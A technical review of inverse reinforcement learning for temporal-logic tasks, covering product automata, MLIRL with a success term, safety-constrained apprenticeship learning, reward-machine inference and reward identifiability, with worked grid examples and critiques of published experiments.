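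where Dₖ(a) is again the response of action a's value to the k-th weight, and the product state is left out to keep the formula short. Applying the product rule to the equation for y gives its derivative:

∂y/∂θₖ = Σ (∂π(a)/∂θₖ) E[y′ | a] + Σ π(a) E[∂y′/∂θₖ | a].

Here y′ is the probability of success from the next product state, and both sums run over actions. The first sum measures the effect of changing the present choice, and is positive when probability shifts towards actions that are more likely to lead to success. The second accounts for the effect of changes in later choices. For a fixed policy the equations are linear, and the learner can solve them in much the same way as the equations for y.

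Success is certain once the robot has visited g, so the probability of success from (A, start) is π(left). Its derivative is π(left) π(right) times the difference between the two actions' responses. When π(left) is 0.01, the factor π(left) π(right) is 0.0099, while the corresponding factor for the log-likelihood of going left is 0.99. The success term contributes only a small gradient when the policy almost always fails, so a fit that starts badly could stall unless a demonstration corrects it.

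The success term is also not convex in the weights, because a softmax probability follows an S-shaped curve. Even if the log-likelihood had only one optimum, adding this term could create others.

As printed, the last equation in the thesis also omits the policy probabilities π(b) from the average response inside the square brackets. If a weight raised the value of both actions equally, the policy would not change, but the printed equation could still give a non-zero derivative. The thesis's formula for the softmax derivative includes the probabilities, so this is probably a misprint. Anyone implementing the method should rederive the equation instead of copying it.

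### What the calculation guarantees

If the transition probabilities are correct, the learner can accurately calculate the probability that any given policy will satisfy the task from every state, including states that no demonstration visited. No theorem ensures that training will raise this probability to any particular level. This result is narrower than Wen and colleagues' claim that the learned reward and DFA together "guarantee a quantitative level of probability" that the policy will satisfy the task.

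Training can leave it low because the features cannot express a successful policy, gradient descent stops at a poor solution, or μ is too small to outweigh the demonstrations. A softmax policy also gives every action a nonzero probability, so there is always some chance of hitting an obstacle that is one wrong move away.

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) adds a verifier to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. The method starts with a policy that meets a safety limit, such as at most a 5% chance of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps. The verifier checks each new policy, and the method keeps only those that meet the limit. When a policy fails, the verifier produces a counterexample, a set of unsafe trajectories whose combined probability exceeds the limit, and the method chooses the next reward weights to try to steer away from it. The final policy is always one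 that passed, so it is guaranteed to meet the limit in the model, but it may be no better at the task than the initial policy.

One of their examples shows why such checks are needed even when the demonstrations are good. On an eight-by-eight grid, an expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering the unsafe squares. They ran ordinary feature matching on 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered those squares. The learned policy had an 82.6% chance of entering them, because the demonstrations contained information about the goal but not about the danger. With the limit set at 5%, the checked method produced a policy with a 4.2% chance of entering them.

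In another test, which involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, a safety limit made the policy safer but worse at balancing. The policy from ordinary feature matching kept the pole up for 165 steps on average but had a 49.1% chance of breaking the safety rule. When that chance was limited to 5%, it fell to 0.04% and the average fell to 83 steps. Zhou and Li built the model for this test from sampled data, so their guarantee applies to the model and only indirectly to the cart.

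MLIRL in the product could use the same safeguard, since it already calculates the success probabilities on every pass. It would need a threshold, an initial policy that meets it, and a rule for discarding weights whose policy falls below it, none of which the objective with μ includes.

In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) set a minimum success probability without strictly enforcing it. They study robots that cannot observe their full state, and use maximum causal entropy IRL with a requirement that the probability of satisfying the formula be at least λ. To keep each step of the optimisation solvable, they let the policy fall short of λ and subtract a penalty for the shortfall. This penalty disappears once the policy reaches λ, whereas the μ term in the 2017 objective keeps trading fit for success however high the success probability already is.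 The final policy may still fall short of λ, and the algorithm guarantees at most a local optimum.

### What the user has to supply

The success calculation depends on a correct formula, correct labels and a correct model of the environment. A user who has all three can find the policy with the highest chance of success without demonstrations, by ordinary planning in the product, as *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* describes. Demonstrations add information about how to do the task, such as which of several successful routes the expert prefers. Planning alone is therefore a natural baseline alongside plain MLIRL.

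An incomplete formula can leave out memory that the task needs. If the user in the three-cell example writes only "eventually y", the DFA no longer distinguishes the two visits to A, and the best fit again chooses left half the time. Half the runs then skip g, but the calculated success probability is still 1 because every run ends at y. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not expect reward learning to recover missing stages. They argue that demonstrations can make up for a missing requirement if the features can express it and it needs no extra memory, as with a rule against entering red squares.

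Wrong labels cause similar errors. If the label on g is missing, the DFA stays at start when the robot enters that cell, and the expert's perfect demonstration ends in the failure stage. It is therefore useful to check before fitting that every demonstration the expert considers successful ends in an accepting state after translation. If one does not, there is an error in the formula, the labels or the expert's judgement. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) handles uncertain labels with a product in which the probability of each change of stage depends on what the labels might be.

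The transition probabilities matter even when the stages are right. Suppose a path runs beside red squares for 20 steps, and the model gives a 0.1% chance of slipping onto red at each step. The calculated chance of getting through is 98%. If the true chance of slipping is 1% per step, the robot gets through only 82% of the time. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) notes that the product can still be defined conceptually when the transition probabilities are unknown, but its own probabilities are unknown too. A learner can still train in the product by trial and error, as in *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (2018), which also converts human demonstrations to fit the product. However, the learner can then only estimate its success probability from experience.

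Many methods for temporal-logic tasks also take the task description as given and assume that the learner can observe its labels, while others drop only one of these assumptions (*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, 2025). Writing the description can be hard, especially when the user also has to define the labels. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, work out what data would be enough to infer a reward machine from states and policy information, without observing labels, rewards or stages.

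Learning the automaton from demonstrations brings back the coverage problem, because the automaton can miss valid ways of completing the task that the expert never showed. *WFA-IRL* (Wang, 2021) uses successful and failed runs to infer a weighted automaton, which scores sequences of events instead of accepting or rejecting them. It then fits costs by maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions in the product, still assuming known transitions and labels. In one task, the robot had to move a ball that blocked a door, fetch a key and open the door. The optimal demonstrations always moved the ball before picking up the key, and the learned automaton recognised only that order. The robot kept to this order in a new room, where carrying the key closer before moving the ball would have cost less.

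## Experiments on temporal-logic tasks

Wen, Papusha and Topcu tested the product automaton and the success term on a small navigation task in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, and Wen's 2019 thesis covers the same experiment. The experiment includes a run of plain MLIRL, so it gives fairly direct evidence of how the baseline handles a task with stages. Later experiments change the reward model, what the robot can observe or the source of the automaton.

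### Three learners on one map

A robot moves up, down, left or right on a ten-by-ten grid. It has to avoid red cells and visit two green cells, in either order, before reaching a yellow cell, where the run ends. Every demonstration starts from the same blue cell and completes the task, and none passes through the upper right of the map.

With r for red, y for yellow, and g₁ and g₂ for the green cells, the task formula is

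(¬r ∧ ¬y) → [(¬r U y) ∧ (¬y U (F g₁ ∧ F g₂)) ∧ F y].

The part before the arrow limits the task to runs that start on neither red nor yellow. Wen and colleagues evidently intend the second "until" to keep the robot off yellow until it has visited both green cells, but it does not. F g₁ ∧ F g₂ is true at the first step of any run that eventually visits both green cells, so the formula would accept a run that visits yellow before the green cells. The error has no effect on this map, because the robot cannot leave yellow. On a map where it could, the goal part would have to be (¬y U g₁) ∧ (¬y U g₂) ∧ F y.

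The published DFA enforces the intended order. It has six stages: nothing visited, only the first green cell visited, only the second visited, both visited, success, and failure. The product automaton therefore has 600 states.

The reward is a weighted sum of five features:

- **Copying:** 1 if the state-action pair appears in the demonstrations, and 0 otherwise.
- **Finishing:** the probability that the action completes the task.
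- **Progress:** the probability that the action brings the robot to the stage "only the second green cell" or "both".
- **Red:** minus the probability that the action leads onto a red cell, so that a positive weight discourages red.
- **Time:** −1 for every step before success.

The progress feature as printed leaves out the stage "only the first green cell", possibly because of a misprint. A robot that starts with the second green cell would therefore earn the progress bonus twice, while one that starts with the first would earn it once.

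Wen and colleagues compared three learners. The first was plain MLIRL on the grid. It had no stages, so its finishing and progress features measured the chance of reaching yellow and the chance of reaching a green cell. The second was MLIRL in the product, and the third added the success term with μ = 0.01. Wen's thesis gives these weights and success probabilities, with the lowest and the average taken over all starting cells:

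| | Plain MLIRL | MLIRL in the product | Product and success term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weight | 8.52 | 9.61 | 10.20 |
| Finishing weight | 4.27 | 2.31 | 1.89 |
| Progress weight | −0.04 | 2.74 | 3.96 |
| Red weight | −0.82 | −0.01 | 8.19 |
| Time weight | 3.73 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| Lowest success probability | 0.0000000069 | 0.430 | 0.962 |
| Average success probability | 0.304 | 0.954 | 0.999 |

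Plain MLIRL's policy completes the task about once in 145 million attempts from its worst starting cell. It does best when it starts in the lower right, where it can easily join a demonstrated route, and worst in the upper middle, where demonstrations are lacking.

The lack of memory probably does not fully explain the low average. A robot could always head for the first green cell, then follow one fixed route to the second and on to yellow. That policy needs no memory, and it works from any starting cell not partway along the route, provided the red cells leave another way to the first green cell. The best memoryless policy would therefore likely average well above 0.304.

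The fitted reward also describes the task poorly. Its red weight is negative, so a step onto red is penalized by only 2.91, compared with 3.73 for a step onto an undemonstrated white cell. A demonstrated step gains 8.52 for copying and loses 3.73 for time, a net gain of about 4.8. If the demonstrations include both orders of the green cells, as the description suggests, they contain routes between those cells in both directions. A robot could circle between the two forever and gain 4.8 at every step. For any discount factor above about 0.47, circling gives a higher return than leaving for yellow, which ends the run, so planning with these weights as the expert's goals would produce a robot that never finishes.

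### How the copying feature hides the danger

MLIRL in the product does much better, but its red weight is still practically zero. Wen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the copying feature lets the learner raise the likelihood by following the demonstrations whenever it can, without learning what they have in common.

The gradient shows how this happens. With β = 1, a copying weight of 9.61 makes the expert's action about 15,000 times as likely as an unmarked action with otherwise equal prospects. The gradient can raise the red weight only where the fitted policy might step from a demonstrated cell onto red, which the expert never did. Once the copying feature has reduced that probability to around one in 15,000, a heavier penalty for red would barely improve the fit.

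The copying weight is hard to interpret. Every demonstrated action has the feature by definition, so a larger weight makes the demonstrations more probable except in states where two of them take different actions. This is the same separation problem as at the muddy junction. The fitted values of 8.5 to 10.2 may mostly reflect when the optimisation stopped.

In the upper right of the map, no action has the copying mark, so the robot has to rely on the other four features. With the product weights, the immediate reward is −2.31 for stepping onto red and −2.32 for stepping onto white. Red is still worse in the long run because it moves the task to the failure stage, where the time penalty never ends and the robot can no longer earn the finishing bonus. This long-run difference is smaller when the robot is farther from finishing. At a discount factor of 0.9 (chosen here for illustration), the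 endless time penalty makes failure 8.1 worse than success for a robot that could finish in 10 steps, but only 1.7 worse for one that would need 25. The lost bonuses shrink in the same way. A softmax policy is therefore more likely to step onto red when the robot is far from finishing, which fits the finding that success in the product was least likely from the upper right.

Adding the success term changes the red weight from −0.01 to 8.19, while the other weights each change by at most about 1.2. The lowest success probability rises from 0.430 to 0.962.

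### How strong the success term has to be

Wen and colleagues repeated the third run with values of μ between 0.000001 and 0.1, using each value three times. They report that the average success probability is very sensitive to μ, but the likelihood of the demonstrations changes only slightly. Their plot of the negative log-likelihood covers μ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and runs from 11.5 to 12.1, so the probability of the demonstrations falls by a factor of at most 1.8 over that range.

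"Very sensitive" describes the worst starting cell better than the average. The average success rate is already 0.954 without a success term, so it has little room to improve. Failures still drop sharply, from about 46 in 1,000 runs to about one.

Such a small μ can work because the demonstrations hardly constrain the red weight: values of zero and eight explain the expert's behaviour almost equally well. Suppose the success term sums over about 100 starting cells. Raising the average from 0.954 to 0.999 then adds about 4.5 to the sum, which at μ = 0.01 equals 0.045 units of log-likelihood. If the optimiser did at least as well on the new objective as the product weights would, the new weights make the demonstrations at most about 5% less probable.

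The sweep shows that the likelihood cannot determine the red weight while the copying feature is present, so something else has to. Wen and colleagues conclude that the success term is necessary, but the sweep does not show this. A prior belief that red is bad might also have worked, as might dropping the copying feature, and they tried neither.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The most serious gap is the lack of a run without the copying feature, because that feature is an unusual choice. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used features such as "puddle" and "ground", which apply to both visited and unvisited cells. The copying feature is zero on every pair that no demonstration contains, which encourages memorisation. Plain MLIRL's score of 0.304 therefore applies only to this feature set, and MLIRL might have done considerably better with just the other four features.

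Moving from plain MLIRL to the product also changes two things at once. The learner gains memory, and its finishing and progress features now refer to the stages of the task. About 94% of the total rise in average success comes with this step, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the memory from that of the better features.

The third learner has a different advantage because it trains on the quantity used to score it. Its score of 0.999 is the average of the success probabilities that the algorithm was maximising, on the same map and with the same transition model. A planner with the formula and no demonstrations could match or beat this. If moves never fail (neither account mentions slips), the planner would succeed with certainty from every cell that has a safe route. The more interesting claim is that the learner reaches 0.999 while keeping the expert's preferences about how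 to do the task. The likelihood of the training demonstrations is some evidence for that, but Wen and colleagues did not test the learner on new demonstrations.

The experiment also uses only one map and a fixed number of demonstrations. It shows that plain MLIRL can fit successful demonstrations and still fail badly in places none of them reached, and that a correct formula can fix this. It provides little evidence of how often either happens on other maps and with other features.

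### A neural reward on new maps

The third chapter of Wen's thesis avoids several of these problems. Its method, task-oriented deep IRL, replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that computes a reward from the robot's surroundings, its action and the stage of the task. The method computes state values with the log-sum-exp rule and maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions in the product. Wen uses the success probability only to score the finished policy, so the method corresponds to MLIRL in the product without the success term, and its test is fairer.

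The task takes place on a grid of coloured cells, where the colours of a cell and its eight neighbours determine the cell's type. For example, five red cells and four black ones make the first target, and nine black cells make an obstacle. The robot must reach three targets in order without entering an obstacle. The network has two hidden layers of 80 units and takes the nine colours around the robot as input. It has no copying feature, and it cannot assign a reward to a particular place because its input does not include the robot's position.

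Wen trained the network on one map with 100 demonstrations, then placed the targets and obstacles at random on new maps and planned again with the learned reward. The average success probability on the new maps was close to 1. A memoryless version failed even on the training map because it had to fit one reward to all stages. A behavioural cloning network that received the stage as input did well on the training map but poorly on the new ones.

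This is better evidence than the 2017 experiment that a reward learned in the product can transfer, but the conditions were favourable. Wen sampled the demonstrations from a softmax policy for a hand-designed reward on the same product, so the learner's model of the expert was right. The moves were deterministic, and the learner had a correct model of them. The comparison with cloning was also uneven, because the reward learner planned with the whole new map, while the thesis describes the cloning network's input only as the current state and stage. If the network received nothing else, it had no information about where the targets were on the new map, and better training could not have fixed that.

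A further test varied the size of the window of cells given to the reward network. With more than 100 demonstrations, a five-by-five window worked as well as a three-by-three one. With fewer, the larger window did worse on new maps, although it contains everything in the smaller one. Wen attributes this to the 16 extra cells, which give the network irrelevant patterns to fit. In the linear case, the copying feature similarly let the learner fit the data in a way that was useless elsewhere.

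### Leaving out a rule

Users will sometimes write an incomplete formula. To test this case, Wen and colleagues removed the requirement to avoid red, trained a policy and scored it on the full task. They found that overall performance was only slightly worse. The policy avoided red from most starting cells but did significantly worse from some cells close to obstacles, such as the one in row 7, column 5. They present the result as a map of success probabilities, without an average or a minimum.

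Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the demonstrations can make up for a missing rule. The result is puzzling, though, because in the product run the demonstrations alone had left the red weight at zero. With the rule gone, entering red no longer leads to the failure stage, so even the indirect deterrent disappears. The most likely explanation is that the copying feature draws the robot onto demonstrated routes, which happen to avoid red, and that the robot is at risk until it reaches one. That would account for the poor results beside obstacles. The red weight from this run could confirm or refute the explanation, but they do not report it.

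In the thesis, Wen repeated the test with the neural reward, removing the rule "never enter an obstacle" from the automaton. Success on new maps fell, especially with few demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the network could learn to avoid the obstacle pattern, because obstacles are bad at every stage and its input includes the colours that identify them. This test had no copying feature to help, so it shows more clearly that data can replace a missing rule.

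Both tests removed a rule about avoiding red or black cells, which can be followed without memory. In the neural version, the reward network could still detect those cells. The 2017 test apparently also kept its feature for red cells, though a user who forgot the rule might have forgotten the feature too. Neither test removed a rule about order, such as "g first" in the three-cell example. Wen and colleagues do not expect demonstrations to make up for a missing rule of that kind, but they did not test this. They also did not try a formula with a false requirement, such as visiting the green cells in a fixed order when the expert uses both orders. The success term would then push the policy away from some of the demonstrations.

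### When the robot sees only part of its surroundings

Djeumou and colleagues gave the learner a rule that the demonstrations it learned from sometimes broke. Their experiments test how much a task description helps, but they do not test MLIRL, because the robots cannot observe the full state and the method builds on maximum causal entropy IRL.

In one task, a robot has to leave a small maze quickly while observing only the walls next to it. Its moves slip 10% of the time, and the formula requires it to stay out of trap cells with a probability of at least 0.9. Some demonstrations came from an expert with the same limited view and others from an expert who could see the whole state. The better-informed expert's demonstrations can make learning harder because six of the maze's cells look identical to the robot. An expert who can tell them apart may act differently in each, which looks inconsistent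 to the robot.

Without the formula, learning from the expert who saw everything lowered the reward of a memoryless policy by 57% and that of a policy with memory by 18%. With the formula, the reward hardly changed, because the formula gave the robot information about the traps that it could not learn from the expert's behaviour.

The effect was larger in a game where the robot must reach an exit without being detected by two patrolling players whose routes it does not know. Djeumou and colleagues report that the learner failed without the formula but found an optimal policy with it, and that the formula helped more when there were few demonstrations.

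Another test used a simulated ground vehicle in a village, with 3,350 states and 944 possible observations. The vehicle saw only four grid cells in each direction and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. A person drove it to a waypoint ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel but often crossing gravel anyway. The temporal-logic formula "no gravel until the goal" had to hold with a probability of at least 0.9. Starting from places where the demonstrations had not started, the policy learned with the formula reached a target without touching gravel, while the policy learned without it drove over gravel.

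The scoring favours the formula here too. Djeumou and colleagues scored the policies with a reward they chose themselves, in which gravel has a weight of −30 and grass −2. A learner with a rule against gravel will do well on that score, whatever else it has learned from the driver. The size of the gain is unclear because, in the sentence reporting a 294% difference, they attribute the improvement to the learner without the formula, which contradicts the rest of the passage. They also write that the formula does not require the vehicle to reach the goal, but it does under the usual definition of "until".

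The experiment is still useful because the demonstrations and the rule disagree. A learner that relied only on the demonstrations would infer that the driver tolerates gravel. Whether that inference is wrong depends on whether the driver was careless or had a reason to cross, and the formula treats the crossing as a mistake without establishing which was the case.

### Learning the automaton from behaviour

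All of these methods need someone to supply the task structure, but several groups have tried to have the learner infer it. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) alternates between learning a DFA and learning a reward. To build the DFA, the algorithm queries whether particular sequences of subgoals complete the task, then proposes an automaton. A counterexample to the proposal starts another round of queries. The method therefore needs a source of reliable answers about the task instead of a written formula, which may be easier to obtain. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a reward machine from the expert's behaviour alone. They include the history in each demonstration and search for the machine with the highest posterior probability. They report that policies trained on the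 inferred reward perform well, and that their method compares favourably with one that can learn only all-or-nothing rewards.

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) show how much behaviour would be enough to identify the structure in an ideal case. The learner knows the transition probabilities, the label of every state, and the exact probability that the expert takes each action after every possible history of labels up to some length. It does not see the rewards or the stages.

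Their method infers that two histories led to different stages if the expert acts differently in the same state after each one. In the three-cell example, the expert goes left from the middle cell at first and right after visiting g, so those two histories cannot belong to the same stage. Each such pair becomes a constraint. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, then finds the smallest machine that meets all the constraints. An ordinary IRL step fits the machine's rewards.

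Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are enough to learn a machine that behaves the same as the true one in that environment after every history, however long. Here |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of stages. For a 16-cell grid and four stages, this length is 256 steps. Much shorter histories sufficed in practice. When the expert patrolled four rooms in a fixed order, histories of six labels left only six machines, which differed only in the names of their stages. When a hallway was added between the rooms, they used histories of nine labels, because the robot now passed through the hallway before each new room.

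One of their examples is directly relevant to the red cells. A robot arm has to stack blocks into arrangement a and then b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. Success earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d earns 0.2 once and then nothing. The solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit the expert's behaviour equally well when allowed up to four stages, but with three stages it found essentially one, which was smaller than the true machine.

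A constant reward, whether 1 or 0, gives the expert no reason to prefer any action. The expert therefore acts completely at random after both success and failure, and the learner cannot tell the two apart from what the expert does next. The expert's earlier choices do show a preference for avoiding d, which a smaller machine can express through its rewards. In Wen's experiment, however, a separate failure stage made red cells an obstacle to success. The learner cannot recover that stage from the expert's behaviour, although a person can add it with a few symbols.

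In the 2026 follow-up, Shehab and colleagues also withheld the labels, so the learner had to work out which cells matter as well as how the stages connect. They tested this on four-by-four grids where moves sometimes slip. In one task, the robot carried goods back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of nine cells, the algorithm recovered the machine and gave the danger zone its own label. The result probably differs from the block-stacking case because this task never ends. A robot with deliveries still to make acts differently from one with nothing left to gain, so failure would show in its later behaviour.

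Even on a grid of 16 cells, histories of up to nine steps for the patrol task without labels gave 382,000 trajectories and 414 million pairs that had to lead to different stages, which took nearly 25 gigabytes to store. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a version that picks the histories most likely to rule out candidate machines and queries the expert's actions after those. It needed about 10,300 trajectories and 292,000 pairs, and cut the running time from about two hours to one. With the larger of the two settings they tried, it had found the right machine by a length of 13 steps in 96.6% of 30 trials.

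These results assume that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities, even after histories that a competent expert would rarely produce. This is possible in principle because the softmax expert takes every action with some probability and so eventually reaches every history. But a nine-step recording shows one action after each of at most nine histories, so seeing a single action after each of the 382,000 histories would require more than 40,000 recordings, and estimating probabilities would require many more. The selective version reduces the number of histories, but someone has to put the expert in the situations the algorithm picks and record the resulting actions. Wang's weighted automaton, by contrast, was learned from runs that had taken place, and recognised only the order of subtasks that the expert had shown.

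## Why the estimate is weak where demonstrations are missing

MLIRL computes a policy for every state, but the likelihood includes only the actions the expert took in the states it visited. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues write that by giving high probability to observed behaviour, the method implicitly gives low probability to unobserved behaviour. This is true of the roads an expert passed up at a junction it reached, but the likelihood has no term for a junction it never reached. The policy there depends on weights learned from other states, or on weights that the demonstrations did not affect.

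### Weights with no gradient

A demonstrated action contributes to the likelihood gradient for a reward weight only if the actions available in that state differ in how much their values change with the weight. For example, demonstrations affect the weight on red ground only if the robot can reach red ground from some visited state and the actions in that state lead to different discounted amounts of it. The expert need not have stepped on red ground, because the planner also computes where the rejected actions would have led.

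If no visited state leads to red ground, the derivative with respect to the red weight is exactly zero whatever the other weights are, and more demonstrations of the same routes leave it at zero. Algorithm 1 starts from random weights, so it returns the red weight at its random starting value. If the user adds a penalty on large weights, only the penalty affects the red weight, and it pulls that weight to zero.

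Zero can be a bad default weight. If the fit gives ordinary ground a weight of −1 because the expert took short routes, red ground at zero has the highest weight on the map. With β = 1, the robot would then choose a road with one red step over an equally long road of ordinary ground 73% of the time.

### A junction the expert never reached

The muddy-road example shows how much depends on the features. The expert takes the dry road in all ten recorded choices. With β equal to 1 and a penalty of half the squared weight, the estimated mud weight was −1.63. Someone now puts the robot at a second junction, across a river with no bridge. Two equally long roads lead to a goal there, one dry and one crossing red ground.

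If red has its own weight, the penalised fit leaves it at zero and the robot crosses red half the time. Without the penalty, the weight would stay at its random starting value, so the robot would cross red 73% of the time if that value were +1 and 27% of the time if it were −1. Both fits would have the same likelihood. If mud and red instead share a "hazard" weight, the fitted value of −1.63 applies to both, and the robot crosses red 16% of the time.

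A separate weight for red ground can also be learned if the expert had a chance to cross it. Suppose the first junction has a third road, over red ground, and the expert takes the dry road all ten times. Each choice is then evidence against red ground as well as mud.

| Features and demonstrations | Fitted red weight | Chance of avoiding red at the new junction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate red weight, no red within reach | 0 | 0.50 |
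| One hazard weight for mud and red | −1.63 | 0.84 |
| Separate red weight, red road passed up ten times | −1.52 | 0.82 |

The last two rows show similar behaviour, but the basis for it is very different. In the last row, the expert turned down red ground ten times. In the row with the shared weight, the 0.84 comes from ten choices about mud and the user's decision to treat red as a kind of mud. An expert who dislikes mud but is indifferent to red would make the same ten choices.

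Staying off a road is also weaker evidence of disliking something further along it, because an expert who can easily turn off later has little reason to avoid the road now. Suppose a side road leads to red ground only after three more forks, and the modelled expert takes the branch towards red half the time at each. With γ = 0.9, a small change in the red weight changes the side road's value by only (0.9 × 0.5)³, or about 0.09, times as much as it would if the red ground were on the side road itself. This effect shrinks further as the red weight falls, because the modelled expert then turns off before the red ground more often.

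### Two claims about unvisited states

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues write that LPIRL, their linear-programming method, is "able to generalize over states that the expert has not visited" because it returns a reward. They add that planning with this reward was less stable than optimising a policy directly. Wen, Papusha and Topcu, in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, found that plain MLIRL did worst where demonstrations were lacking. The two claims are compatible because the experiments used different features.

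The 2011 grid had one feature for each region, so a demonstration that crossed a single square gave information about the rest of that square's region. The expert could reach every region, so staying out of one was also evidence about its weight. With features like these, a learned reward generalises to unvisited squares.

The 2017 red feature also applied to every red cell, visited or not, so its weight should have worked like the hazard weight. The copying feature prevented this, as described earlier. The same effect appears in the road example when a copying feature, with the same penalty on its weight, is added to the ten choices between dry and mud. Both features then help explain the expert's choices, so the mud weight shrinks from −1.63 to −1.06. At a new muddy junction, where the copying feature applies to neither option, the robot avoids mud with probability 0.74 instead of 0.84.

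Suppose the data also included 90 choices between pairs of identical dry roads, and the expert happened to take the same road of each pair every time. Without the copying feature, these choices would change nothing, because the two roads have the same features. With it, they raise the copying weight to 3.34, which explains nearly all of the expert's behaviour, and the mud weight shrinks to −0.26. The extra data make the reward worse at a new junction, where the robot now avoids mud with probability 0.57, although the ten choices about mud are the same as before.

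### Rewards that no amount of the same behaviour can separate

Full coverage would not settle the reward either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the learner knows the softmax expert's exact action probabilities in every state, along with the transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature. They then describe every reward that would produce this policy π. Under the log-sum-exp rule, log π(s, a) equals β(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and solving for the reward gives

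r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(s, a) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′).

For a given policy, every function v of the state is the value function of exactly one reward consistent with that policy. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, an unrestricted reward has 400 numbers. The policy imposes 300 independent constraints on them, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for each cell.

Any two of these rewards differ by a term of the form ψ(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) ψ(s′), known as potential shaping. The term adds ψ for the robot's current state and subtracts the discounted, expected ψ of the next one. This raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the softmax policy does not change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the likelihood is therefore flat along these directions. Its method uses a normalisation to select one reward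 from each such set, a convention that makes the answer unique but adds no evidence about the expert. The 2011 averaging rule has the same flat directions, because raising every action value in a state by ψ also raises their average by ψ.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the scale of the reward as one ambiguity when the expert is optimal. A softmax expert with a known β removes this ambiguity, because larger reward weights make its choices more consistent.

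Rules imposed on the expert add another ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an expert who maximises reward plus entropy subject to constraints, and proves that behaviour no longer identifies the reward up to potential shaping when an inequality constraint is active. If an employer forbids a driver to take the muddy road more than one time in ten, for example, the driver may take it exactly that often. Without the rule, this behaviour would imply a mud weight of −2.20. With the rule, any weight of −2.20 or higher fits, including the positive weight of a driver who enjoys mud. A learner that does not know about the rule will mistake the driver's compliance for a dislike of mud.

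### Moving the reward to different dynamics

Potential shaping is harmless while the environment stays the same, since every reward in the set gives the same policy in every state, but it can be disastrous when the environment changes. Suppose a left turn leads to a town with a bakery and a right turn leads to a town without one. The bakery is worth 2.20 to the expert after discounting, so with β = 1 the expert turns left nine times in ten. Setting v to zero in the formula above gives another reward that fits perfectly. It assigns log 0.9 to turning left, log 0.1 to turning right, and zero to the bakery.

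If builders then swap the roads, the bakery reward makes the robot turn right nine times in ten. The other reward, which is behavioural cloning written as a reward, still makes it turn left nine times in ten. We cannot use the original recordings to tell this second reward apart from the expert's real preference.

Recordings from a second environment can help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if two softmax experts share a reward but face different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies determine that reward up to a constant, provided the two settings differ enough. With 100 cells and four moves, the two value functions contain 200 unknown numbers, and there are 400 equations to solve for them, one for each state-action pair. The learner must still know each setting's discount factor and transitions.

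"Enough" is partly a matter of degree. In the bakery example, a few choices recorded after the swap would distinguish the two rewards, because one predicts a left turn 10% of the time and the other 90%. If the builders instead left the roads alone but each turn led to the wrong town 1% of the time, the bakery reward would predict a left turn 89.6% of the time and the cloning reward 90%. It would take more than 20,000 choices to separate those predictions by two standard errors.

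*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) analyzes when a reward learned from experts in two environments transfers to a new one. Each environment leaves a set of reward changes undetermined, and this set always includes the constants. The paper shows that checking whether the two sets share only the constants is not enough to ensure that the learned reward transfers well. Its theorem uses the second principal angle between the sets, which is the smallest angle between them once the shared constants are set aside. The larger this angle, the better the learned reward transfers to any new environment.

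A two-dimensional example shows why the angle matters. If each environment confines the reward to a strip within ε of a line, the reward must lie where the strips overlap. Measured from the centre of the overlap, the error is at most about 1.4ε when the strips cross at right angles, but it can reach about 115ε when they cross at one degree, because the overlap is then a long, thin diamond.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies the 2024 results to the opposite case, where the environments are all similar, meaning that the largest angle between their sets is small. A reward learned in one environment will then transfer to the others nearby. This supports reusing a robot's reward when its floor gets slightly more slippery, but not using that reward on a different robot.

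Knowing the discount factors is a demanding condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied experts who share a reward but discount the future at different, unknown rates. In its toy domain, with only two experts' policies, each pair of discount factors the researchers tried had exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With the full set of experts, a reward could fit only under the true discount factors.

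Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to restrict the reward. Zeng and colleagues recommend rewards that depend only on the state for transfer, describing them as insensitive to changes in the dynamics. This works in the bakery example, where such a reward could be attached to the town but not to the turn. It fails for a robot that patrols a grid coloured like a chessboard forever, moving to a neighbouring square at each step. Every route alternates between black and white, so a bonus for black squares adds the same amount to every route from a given square and does not change the likelihood. If the robot were then allowed to stand still, a large enough bonus would make it stay on a black square.

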